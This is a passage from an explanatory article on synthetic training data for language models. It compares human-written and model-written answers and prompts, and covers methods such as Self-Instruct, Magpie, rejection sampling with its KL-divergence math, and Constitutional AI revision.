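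Neither experiment removes the advantage of a stronger teacher, so the team also had Mistral reword the human GSM8K solutions in its own style and kept the 73.7% that still ended in the right answer. Mistral scored 51.0% when trained on these, compared with 43.4% when trained on all the human originals. This gain is nearly half of GPT-4's 16-point advantage, achieved without GPT-4 and with fewer examples. On algebra, Mistral could correctly reword only 24% of the solutions. It scored 19.6% when trained on those and 17.4% when trained on the human originals for the same problems, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

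Familiarity alone can't make a training answer useful, because the student's own writing is the most familiar text to it, and training on a plain sample of that writing teaches it very little. A good training answer probably needs to be correct where the student would have gone wrong, in wording the student might have used. Ren and colleagues tested nearly this by asking GPT-4 to fix the errors in the student's own drafts while changing as little as possible. Mistral trained on its corrected drafts scored 31.4% on algebra and 56.2% on GSM8K, close to its scores when trained on GPT-4's own solutions, although the corrected drafts were shorter on average.

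The experiment has limits that make human-written answers look weaker than they might be. The human solutions come from existing datasets, and many are terse. One of the algebra solutions applies the distance formula in a single line, then gives a second method in another sentence or two. An annotator told to explain each step to a learner would have written something quite different. Both student models were also small models from 2023 that had already gone through chat training, so they had a settled style that human text could clash with. A base model has no such style yet, so familiarity could affect it less.

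### A model that learns from its own solutions

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained PaLM 2, the company's main language model at the time, on its own solutions, without a stronger teacher. The model attempted each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH 32 times, and the team used an answer key to find the attempts with the right final answer. They fine-tuned the model on up to ten of these per question, then used the improved model to generate the next set. They did the same for APPS, a collection of introductory programming problems, with 64 attempts per problem and test cases instead of an answer key.

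They call the method ReST-EM. In each round it adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to solution $y$ for question $x$, and $r$ is 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. The expectation is an average over all the sampled solutions. Since a failed solution contributes zero, the formula amounts to ordinary SFT on the correct ones.

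Models trained this way did substantially better than models trained on the human solutions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the datasets typically have one human solution per question, while the model could supply ten. They therefore ran a stricter version on about 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had produced at least one correct solution. They trained one copy of the model on the human solution to each question and another on a randomly chosen correct model solution. The copy trained on model solutions still scored higher.

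This is the cleanest test of (b) among the experiments here, as the questions and the number of examples were the same and no stronger model was involved. Singh and colleagues offer an explanation much like Ren's, that a model's own solutions are closer to what it already tends to write. However, the choice of questions favours the model, because the team left out the third that it had never solved, where it could learn the most from a person's solution. The result also depends on checking the model's solutions against an answer key. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on its own unchecked output, the model did not improve.

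In a related test, the smaller PaLM 2-S did better when trained on solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L, one per question, than when trained on human solutions, even though the human set covered more questions. ReST-EM also helped the larger model at least as much as the smaller one. It raised the MATH score of PaLM 2-S by 5.9 points and that of PaLM 2-L, which started higher, by 6.3. This is some reason to expect the result to carry over to models stronger than Mistral-7B.

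Most of the gain came in the first round. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per question gave 40.3%, so three rounds worked slightly better than one with the same total number of samples. On APPS, performance fell on new problems in the second round but kept rising on the training problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems.

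Differences of about a point deserve some caution here. In another test, the model did slightly worse with 4,000 training questions than with 2,000. The team attributed this to variation between runs, but lacked the resources to repeat the experiment enough times to measure it.

### When the prompts are synthetic too

An early comparison, *Unnatural Instructions* (2022), varied the tasks as well as the answers. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues started with 15 examples and had an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 invent new tasks and answer them. (Scialom later gave the interview that Lambert drew on.) They fine-tuned one copy of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 64,000 of these generated examples and an identical copy on 64,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection that people had assembled from existing language tasks.

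The model trained on generated data scored 42.0 on a test of basic language abilities, against 34.6 for the model trained on human-curated data. It scored higher on difficult reasoning tasks in their original format, 16.0 to 10.2, and matched the other model when the same tasks appeared as questions with added instructions. It scored lower on Super-Natural Instructions' own test set, 51.9 to 54.0, where the other model had the advantage of a familiar format.

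These results are surprising because only 56.5% of the 200 generated examples that Honovich and colleagues checked by hand were fully correct. The generated tasks were more varied, though, and variety may have mattered more than accuracy. The model wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the experiment can't separate their effects and provides little evidence on whether the *answers* were better than a person's.

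Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that human data worked better on a different kind of task. They trained Llama-3-8B on fact verification, where a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and on question answering based on a passage. They kept the passages and the number of training examples fixed while replacing more and more of the human examples with ones from GPT-3.5. On all eight datasets, purely synthetic data led to worse results than the same amount of human data.

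On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with model-written ones lowered performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from replacing the last 10%. With 5,000 training examples, including just 125 human ones reliably gave better results than including none. The pattern held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the data.

One possible explanation is that people also wrote the test questions, so a few human examples taught the student what to expect. Ashok and May checked this by training on some fact-verification datasets and testing on others, and more synthetic data still led to lower scores. Quirks of a single dataset are therefore an unlikely cause, but people wrote the questions in the other datasets too. The generated questions and answers were longer than the human ones and reused more of the passage's wording. A student trained only on these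 examples might learn to match words between passage and question, and then do badly when a person phrased the question differently.

This experiment also changes more than the answers, since GPT-3.5 generated the claims and questions too. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, people wrote all the questions. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A developer with real prompts can have a model write the answers, but may lose something by having it invent the prompts.

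Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones, which bears on the cost claim, version (c). They found that performance $y$ grows with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples $n$:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log n$$

They then added 200 human examples, measured the new performance $y^*$, and solved for the number of purely synthetic examples that would do as well:

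$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

The median number of additional synthetic examples was 237 on FEVER and 16,905 on WANLI, both fact-verification datasets. On two question-answering datasets, it was 6,006 for ROPES and 36,901 for FairyTaleQA. So one human example was worth between about one and about 185 synthetic examples.

Honovich and colleagues put the price of an example at $0.02 for a model in 2022 and at least $0.50 for a person, 25 times as much. At those prices, the first 200 human examples would have been the cheaper way to improve on three of the four datasets, although having people write all 5,000 would have been very expensive. The estimates of how much synthetic data would match those 200 examples are sensitive to small errors, however. If each doubling of the synthetic data adds one point, a one-point error in the score doubles or halves the estimate. Matching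 a five-point gain from the human examples would take $2^5 = 32$ times as much synthetic data, while matching a four-point gain would take only 16 times as much. Ashok and May themselves advise against reading the figures literally.

### Style, facts and local habits

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known warning about model-written answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned openly available models on ChatGPT's answers, including conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and did worse on some.

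The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the best-trained imitation model 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, dropped from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. In one example, the imitation model laid out its explanation of a machine learning method as confidently as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was entirely wrong.

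The experiment had no human-written training set, so it doesn't show that human writers do better. Gudibande and colleagues favour the explanation that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge. This applies to human-written answers too. If the answers contain facts that the student model has never learned, training may teach it to guess, and an expert's answer full of unfamiliar facts could have this effect just as ChatGPT's could. The team recommended imitation as a way to avoid paying annotators when the base model is already strong. They also found that narrow data worked better, with the same model scoring 27 after training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions.

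A Polish project ran into the same limit with data that people had mostly written or assembled. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) report that more than 50 annotators, all university graduates, wrote or adapted about 38,000 of the training examples for a family of Polish chat models. The team converted another 34,000 from existing language datasets. Fewer than 6,000, or about 7%, came from models. In *PLLuM* (2025), a companion paper on the models, the team says it limited the share of synthetic data to reduce the risk of relying on it too much.

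When the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-70B base model on this corpus, it scored 38.7% on a test of Polish language and culture, while Meta's own chat version scored 47.8%. Meta's version had also gone through several rounds of RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers. When the team continued pre-training the base model on about 150 billion tokens, mostly of Polish text, before fine-tuning it on the same instruction data, it scored 65.2%, because the pre-training supplied knowledge that the human-written answers could not.

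Human writing did help with conventions. In a formal Polish e-mail, the line after the greeting starts with a lowercase letter, and no comma separates the closing phrase from the signature. GPT-4's Polish e-mails followed the English rules on both points. They also opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which sounds odd in Polish. The project's early models switched between the Polish and English conventions, and fewer than 100 carefully written e-mails were enough to make them follow the Polish conventions. Some of the English habits came back after the team later trained its models on preferences between model-written answers.

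Pęzik and colleagues conclude that handwritten data is indispensable for languages like Polish. Their e-mail example supports a narrower conclusion, that handwritten data is useful where the available models tend to make the same mistake. A stronger multilingual model might write a good Polish e-mail, or might do so once given the rules. The 100 examples are also a very small part of a training set. As with Ashok and May's 125 examples, most of the benefit came from an amount of data that one or two people could write in about a week.

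### Which author suits which task

For mathematics and programming, (b) looks true as long as a model can answer the questions correctly at least some of the time. Ren's and Singh's teams both found this, using different student models and different sources of solutions, and Singh's team didn't need a stronger model. A model that fails at every attempt has no correct solution of its own to learn from. A developer can then get one from a stronger model, but if no model can solve the problem, only a specialist can supply the solution. This agrees with the exception Lambert made in 2026 for the hardest reasoning problems.

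For tasks based on a given document, a mostly model-written training set with one or two hundred human-written examples seems a sensible default, especially if a model also writes the questions. For factual knowledge, who writes the answers matters less than the student model's pre-training. A developer who wants the model to follow a particular convention, such as that of Polish e-mails or a company's house style, should probably start with a small set of human-written examples and check that the model still follows the convention after later training.

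The evidence is weaker for advice and conversation, which include the career prompt. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) compares several ways of using GPT-4o to train small models to write empathetic replies. The small models did better when GPT-4o improved an existing draft, written by a person or a model, than when it wrote the reply from scratch. This suggests that human drafts can help, but model drafts also worked, and the researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, which may simply favor the same qualities that GPT-4o added when revising.

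Familiarity still seems to matter in current models. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting Qwen3.8-27B from reading tokens to reading individual bytes. The original model generated all the dialogue used in the conversion. In one comparison, training the model to reproduce prompt text written by others made its predictions 26% worse on code and 16% worse on English. The damage disappeared when it trained only on the reply. More than half of the training signal still came from human-written Wikipedia text, used to teach the converted model to read for knowledge. The project didn't compare human and model answers to the same prompts, so it supports the proposed mechanism more than the claim itself.

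Answers written by specialists might do much better than the human-written answers in these experiments. Ren's and Singh's teams used existing solutions from datasets, and Pęzik's annotators mostly had degrees in linguistics or other humanities. A fairer test would train a current base model on answers in which mathematicians or lawyers explain each step at the length a model would use. It should also include a version of those answers that the model being trained has reworded and someone has checked, because Mistral gained more than seven points on GSM8K from human solutions after rewriting them in its own style.

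## Writing and collecting the prompts

When a model writes the answers, the developer still has to choose the prompts, which determine which skills the student is trained on. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 prompts from a mixture of web pages and documents about mathematics and programming, and another 100,000 from web pages alone. Llama-3-8B solved 58.3% of GSM8K's word problems after training on the mixture and 50.3% after training on the web-only set. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares answers to general requests, the two versions scored almost the same (15.6 and 15.5).

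Prompts also stay useful for longer than answers. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) used prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots in 2023. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on the chatbots' original answers, keeping the best one where a prompt had several. It scored 4.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations that GPT-4 grades. When they trained it on new answers from the largest Llama 3.1 model instead, it scored 6.82. A team can therefore keep a good set of prompts and replace the answers in every round.

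### Growing a list from seeds

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed that a model can turn a short list of tasks into a very long one. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. They then repeated four steps with the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training:

1. Show the model eight tasks from the pool, six by people and two that it wrote earlier, and have it continue the list.
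2. Have it decide whether each new task is a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
3. Have it write an example input and an answer. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and then writes an input to match, because otherwise nearly every sentence it wrote for a grammar check was grammatical.
4. Discard tasks that are too similar to existing ones or that mention pictures, and add the rest to the pool.

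The result was 52,445 tasks written by GPT-3. One of the team checked 200 of them and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% came with an acceptable answer. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Much of that gain probably came from learning to respond at all, since GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text before this training.

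The similarity check in step 4 uses a measure called ROUGE-L. For two prompts of $m$ and $n$ words, it is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both prompts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Wang and colleagues rejected a new task if it scored 0.7 or more against any task in the pool. Suppose the pool contains "List five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for my career". Changing the last word to "marriage" leaves eight of the nine words in place, so the new prompt scores 0.89 and the filter rejects it, though it asks for quite different advice. "How can I start enjoying my job again?" shares only the word "my" and scores 0.12. The filter keeps it, though it is almost the same request as the original.

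### Topic trees and added constraints

A list that grows from seeds may never reach subjects that the seeds don't suggest. NVIDIA's team, in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, listed the subjects first. It asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for broad topics, then for subtopics of each, and added some topics by hand to reach 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions about each topic, as well as writing tasks such as an essay or a newsletter. Its questions were usually very short, so the team had it go back and make them more detailed. A path through the tree might lead from work to burnout to "How do I recover from burnout?", and the revision might add that the person is an accountant who can't take time off. (This example is invented.)

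In addition to topics, the team used about 17,000 keywords for mathematics and 12,000 for Python. Some came from Wikipedia entries that Mixtral had classified as relevant, and others were terms that appeared often in Python code.

NVIDIA's team also randomly selected some of the prompts and added requirements that a program can check, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs". Some requirements applied to the rest of the conversation, and others told the model to revise its previous answer. This makes an easy prompt harder with little effort, but counting paragraphs doesn't show whether their content is good.

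### Starting from a document

Real requests usually come from a particular person with a particular problem. A document can supply both, unlike a topic such as "burnout". In a simple use of web pages, NVIDIA's team had Mixtral write a question about a page or a request to summarise it, and then added the page itself to the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues used documents to invent the user as well as the question. They collected 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, most of them with real users, and reduced these to 29,000 demanding prompts. For each prompt, they found a related web page and had a model imagine who might have asked the question and why. These became examples for the reverse process, in which a model reads a new page, imagines a user and a motive, and writes what that user would ask. For instance, the model read a page about thyroid nodules, imagined a medical researcher,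 and wrote a question about designing a better diagnostic test. The full set, SynthQuestions, has a million prompts.

The documents seem to matter a lot. When the team had a model write new prompts from the human examples alone, without a document, user or motive, Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score fell from 58.3% to about 45%, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 15.6 to under 11. Selection may explain some of the drop, because SynthQuestions contains only the highest-scoring prompts on each topic.

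A prompt written from a document can also leave out information needed to answer it. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) check their humanities and social science prompts for this. A model answers the prompt without seeing the document, and a judge compares the answer with the document. If the main points differ, the team discards the pair. Adding this check raised the trained model's average score on 16 benchmarks from 51.3 to 55.2.

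### Having the model write the user's turn

The simplest method uses no seeds, topics or documents. A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers show where the user's message and the model's answer begin. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn. Since the model predicts likely next text, it wrote a user's message, such as a question about what materials to use for building a nest. The team then gave it that message as an ordinary prompt to get an answer. Because the two steps were separate, they could sample more randomly for the prompts, to get variety, and less randomly for the answers, to get accuracy.

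Writing prompts this way takes very little time. Generating a million examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 3.5 hours for the prompts and 150 hours for the answers. A team can therefore generate far more prompts than it needs and have the model answer only the best ones.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the model retains an implicit memory of the prompts in its training data. If so, the method gives outsiders a rough copy of a company's private prompt mixture, including its balance of request types. That copy is much less useful to the company itself. Over half of the prompts from the 70-billion-parameter model were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

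### Tasks for agents

Many newer prompts are for agents, models that work through a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. A developer has to supply the tools and data for these prompts as well as the request. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had an agent build all three. For trip planning, the agent collects information about hotels, restaurants and sights, stores it in a database, and writes tools for searching it. The agent then proposes a simple task, along with a solution and a program that checks the solution, and makes the task harder step by step.

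One finished task asks for a plan for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and each have at least four stars. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that fits takes a long search, but a program can check a proposed plan immediately.

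The team ended up with 4,417 such tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50, the DeepSeek model that wrote the tasks succeeded 12% of the time on its first attempt, while GPT-5, the best outside model tested, succeeded 62% of the time. The DeepSeek model built each task up from an easy version with a known solution, which is probably why it could write tasks that it usually failed. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved its results on three other tests of tool use. Training only on coding and search tasks did not, which is further evidence that the choice of prompts determines which skills a model learns.

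Agent tasks need a connection to something real for much the same reasons as chat prompts. According to *OpenForgeRL* (2026), models that invent tasks from nothing tend to produce impossible or unoriginal ones, so the project has its agents browse existing tasks and tools first. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a stricter method that maps which tools produce the information other tools need, then samples each task as a path through that map, so that no task can depend on a tool that doesn't exist. For coding, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes inserting bugs into existing programs and writing matching bug reports. *SynthTools* (2025), by contrast, is fully generated, and contains almost 80,000 tasks in 6,800 environments that language models wrote and simulated.

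DeepSeek has since trained a model to write better tasks, rewarding it for ones that are difficult and free of serious flaws. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training to the scale, diversity and checkability of its generated data and environments. This is believable because the team kept the training algorithms standard, but it improved all three properties together, so their separate effects are unknown. The team also built many of the tasks from sessions that employees and outside partners sent back after using the model in their daily work, including sessions where it had failed.

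### Whether people's prompts are still better

NVIDIA's team inferred from indirect evidence that real prompts are more difficult and complex than its synthetic ones. Mixtral answered both the synthetic prompts and prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the team's reward model gave the answers to the real prompts lower helpfulness scores on average. The inference seems likely to be right, but real users also make typos, leave out context and ask for things a model should refuse, all of which can lower the score. Mixtral had also written the synthetic prompts and may have produced few that were hard for it to answer.

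Ma and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took the first message from each LMSYS conversation and removed toxic conversations and duplicates, which left 453,889 prompts. Models answered these prompts, and the team compared the results with Magpie data, in which a model wrote both the prompts and the answers. Two of the comparisons used the same answering model and the same number of examples for both sets. With about 49,000 examples answered by Llama 3.1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.20 on MT-Bench after training on people's prompts and 5.61 after training on Magpie's. With 200,000 examples answered by Google's Gemma 2, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

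These gaps are several times larger than the variation the team saw when it resampled the answers, but the comparison may have favoured the human prompts. The smaller human set contained the best-scoring 11% of the available examples, which may have been a stricter selection than Magpie's. The same research group also created MT-Bench and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the test may resemble the human prompts more than Magpie's. With larger sets, human prompts also did better for two other base models but not for Ai2's OLMo 2, which scored 6.49 with them and 6.85 with Magpie. That version of Magpie included longer conversations, and OLMo 2 still did better with human prompts on the first question of each test conversation but worse on the second.

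The approach partly carried over to Japanese. The team translated the prompts by machine, had models answer them in Japanese, and trained five base models. Trained on Gemma 2's answers, four of the five beat their developers' own chat versions on a Japanese MT-Bench. The training helped with writing, role-play and science, but answers about Japanese history, finance and manners improved clearly only when the base model had received extra pre-training on Japanese text. The Polish project found the same limit. Translation may have added to the problem, since people writing in English would seldom have asked about Japanese manners.

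Prompts based on documents may have closed some of the gap since then. Peng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model on up to 230,000 examples from each of several datasets. The model averaged 57.8 with their own document-based data, 54.6 with Magpie, 53.4 with SynthQuestions and 51.7 with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. But the answers in these datasets come from different models, and WildChat's come from older versions of ChatGPT. Those older answers could easily account for WildChat's last place, since new answers added more than two and a half points out of ten in the experiment with LMSYS prompts. SynthQuestions, which also uses documents, scored slightly below Magpie, so using documents doesn't guarantee better results.

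Zhu and colleagues provide another hint. Llama-3-8B scored 16.8 on AlpacaEval after training on their 29,000 selected human prompts and 18.9 after training on a million synthetic ones. The synthetic prompts won, but it took about 35 times as many of them to gain two points. To settle the question, one model would have to answer equal numbers of human and document-based prompts, selected equally strictly. Until someone runs that comparison, a developer with real prompts should probably keep the hard ones and use generated prompts to fill the gaps. (Some developers also pay experts to write difficult prompts.)

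### Checking a set of prompts

Near-duplicates waste effort and give one kind of request too much weight. Comparing words can miss them, as the career example showed. Zhu and colleagues instead turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They grouped prompts whose similarity exceeded 0.85 and kept one from each group. This would probably catch the two versions of the career question, but it could also discard a useful mathematics problem that resembles another with different numbers.

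To check coverage, a team can have a model sort the prompts by subject and type of task, then compare the result with what users ask for. Planning for coverage in advance is easier. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes starting with a broad list of concepts, dividing it into detailed scientific topics, and finding documents for each topic before generating any prompts.

Difficulty depends on the current checkpoint, so a team has to measure it by having that checkpoint try the prompts. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each of three:

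| Prompt | Correct attempts | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| What is 15% of 80? | 8 of 8 | Answers the model already gives |
| Plan a trip within a tight budget | 3 of 8 | Three good plans and five bad ones to compare |
| Plan a trip with a very complicated set of rules | 0 of 8 | No correct plan to learn from |

With rejection sampling, the arithmetic question adds an answer the model already gets right, and the complicated trip adds nothing. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. A common version, which DeepSeek uses, compares each attempt's reward with the average for that prompt. If a correct plan earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average for the tight-budget trip is 0.375. Correct plans score 0.625 above the average, so training makes them more likely, and wrong plans score 0.375 below it, so training makes them less likely. For the other two prompts, every attempt's reward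 equals the average, so training has nothing to reinforce.

A prompt may be useful even if the model fails it eight times. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. With 100 attempts, that falls to 0.6%. DeepSeek's team kept its general agent tasks only if the model solved them at least once in 100 attempts. A prompt that fails this test may contain a mistake, or it may be too hard for now, in which case the team could try it again in a later round. For the career prompt, which has no correct answer, a team can look at how much the reward model's scores vary between attempts.

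A team can also adjust the difficulty of a task instead of discarding it. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes enlarging the database behind each task while leaving the tools the same. With the larger databases, the share of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% to 42% when it had to call the tools directly, but stayed above 87% when it could write programs to call them. The same task may therefore be too hard for a model that has to call tools directly and too easy for one that can write programs.

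Finally, the prompts must not include questions from the tests the team will use to measure progress. Zhu and colleagues removed human prompts that resembled questions in AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another test of general requests. Wang and colleagues wrote their seeds without consulting their test set. They also left newer InstructGPT models out of one comparison because OpenAI had trained those models on recent user data, which probably included the test questions.

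Generated prompts need to be checked for test questions even when the seeds are clean, because a generator trained on a test question may reproduce it. A search for identical wording will miss paraphrases and translations, so a team should compare embeddings and read the closest matches. The team can also write some new test questions after finalising the training set and keep them private.

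## Generating the answers

Once a developer has the prompts, it has to choose a model to write the answers. It also needs a way to get better answers than usual from that model, especially if no stronger model exists to copy from.

### Choosing the writer

The latest checkpoint is the obvious choice for generating answers. Its answers improve from round to round and are in a style the model already uses. But a model learns little from its own answers exactly as sampled, so the team has to select or revise them.

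If a stronger teacher model is available, its first draft may already be good enough. This option became harder to use with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A student model benefits from training on that reasoning, but according to Lambert's lecture slides, companies selling access to closed models stopped returning it. Developers now use open models as teachers more often, because anyone with the weights can generate the full text.

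The third option is a specialist model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes one for programming, which Meta's team made by copying the model during pre-training and training the copy on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. After further training on coding prompts and preferences, the copy generated the candidate answers to coding prompts. The team made a multilingual specialist in a similar way and used it to collect better annotations in languages other than English. A specialist doesn't have to be larger than the general model, because its advantage comes from the extra training on one subject.

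### Keeping the best of K answers

Rejection sampling keeps whichever of $K$ answers to a prompt $x$ gets the highest score $r$ from the reward model:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_K\}} r(x, y)$$

The answers have to differ for this to work. For the career prompt, one might suggest five kinds of holiday, another might lecture the user about gratitude, and a third might offer five different things to try at work.

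A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks its most probable next token, and at a higher one it picks less probable tokens more often. For languages other than English, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes drawing the temperature at random between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds. High values produced some inventive answers, but also some that switched language for no reason, so the team used 0.6 in the final round. The team also checked each answer's language and script before scoring. For example, if a user types Hindi in Latin letters, the answer shouldn't be in Devanagari.

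In later rounds the team added system prompts, instructions placed before the user's message, to guide the tone, style or format of the answers according to the task. With a system prompt for code, the model added useful comments and used clearer variable names.

If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it is easy to work out what Meta's 10 to 30 samples achieve:

| K | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest win rate against one ordinary answer | Largest KL divergence, in nats |
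|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% | 1.40 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 97% | 2.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 3.62 |

A score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean is higher than about 94% of the model's ordinary answers, and a score 2.04 above is higher than about 98%. Selecting these high-scoring answers is how a model can write training data that is better than its average answer. If the next checkpoint learns to give such answers on its first attempt, the following round starts from a higher average. But the returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 samples to 30 adds half a standard deviation, and going from 30 to 100 adds slightly less, though each step at least triples the number of samples.

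The win rates come from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* proves that the chosen answer beats a fresh one at most $K/(K+1)$ of the time, as judged by the same reward model. This is because each of $K+1$ answers from the same model is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one is the best once in $K+1$ times.

The last column measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of a ratio: how probable an answer is with selection, divided by how probable it was without. Suppose an answer scores higher than a fraction $u$ of everything the model might write. To be selected, it has to beat $K-1$ other answers, which happens with probability $u^{K-1}$, and it could have come up on any of the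 $K$ attempts. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by $K u^{K-1}$. For selected answers the average of $\log u$ is $-1/K$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log K + (K-1)\left(-\frac{1}{K}\right) = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A divergence of 1.4 nats means selection makes the chosen answers, on a geometric average, about four times as probable as before, and 2.4 nats means about eleven times. Developers want a small divergence because a model that stays close to the original probably keeps most of its other abilities.

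Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is accurate when the model hardly ever writes the same answer twice, as with a few paragraphs of career advice. For a yes-or-no question where the model gives each answer half the time, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $K$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit in a different way and proves that selection raises the average reward.

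The table covers only the score, however, which may be a poor guide to quality. If score and quality are both normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the expected gain in quality is $\rho$ times the gain in score. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 30 answers is expected to be about 1.0 standard deviations better than average, less than a perfect judge would gain by picking the best of 5. Raising $K$ to 100 would increase this to only about 1.25. A team with a mediocre reward model should therefore improve it before generating more samples.

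Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, measured how much selecting answers helps the model trained on them. Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They trained separate copies of two small models on the best answers, the worst answers and ordinary samples, then averaged each copy's scores on two tests in which a model judge compares answers. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B scored 13.9 with the best answers, 13.8 with ordinary ones and 12.0 with the worst. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 17.4, 16.8 and 15.1, in the same order.

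So the worst answers clearly hurt the student, while the best ones helped only a little. This seems odd, because the worst of five should be as far below the average as the best is above it. Perhaps the reward model was good at recognising bad answers but couldn't rank the good ones, which would fit the Llama 2 team's argument that preference training mainly removes a model's worst output. Or perhaps a student learns about as much from a decent answer as from an excellent one. Either way, the student improved much less than one might expect from the table.

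### Rewriting answers to fit written principles

Selection can't supply many answers of a kind that the model almost never writes. Choosing the best of $K$ answers multiplies the probability of any kind of answer by at most $K$, so a kind that turns up once in 10,000 attempts would make up at most 0.3% of a best-of-30 training set. A team that wants more of these answers can have the model revise what it wrote.

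Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this at Anthropic. They wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without people having to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and started from a model that had learned only to be helpful. The procedure went like this:

1. Give the model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. In one example the user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
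2. Draw one of the principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer accordingly. The model points out that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Ask for a new version that fixes the problem. The model now advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on the prompts and the revised answers, without the criticisms.

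The team used 182,831 such prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. These prompts yielded about 730,000 revised answers. To keep the new model helpful, the team also included the original model's ordinary answers to about 135,000 everyday prompts.

A model can correct an answer it has just given because checking whether the answer breaks a stated rule is much easier than responding to the user's request, which encourages the model to comply. The rule also contains information about what the developer wants that the user's prompt does not.

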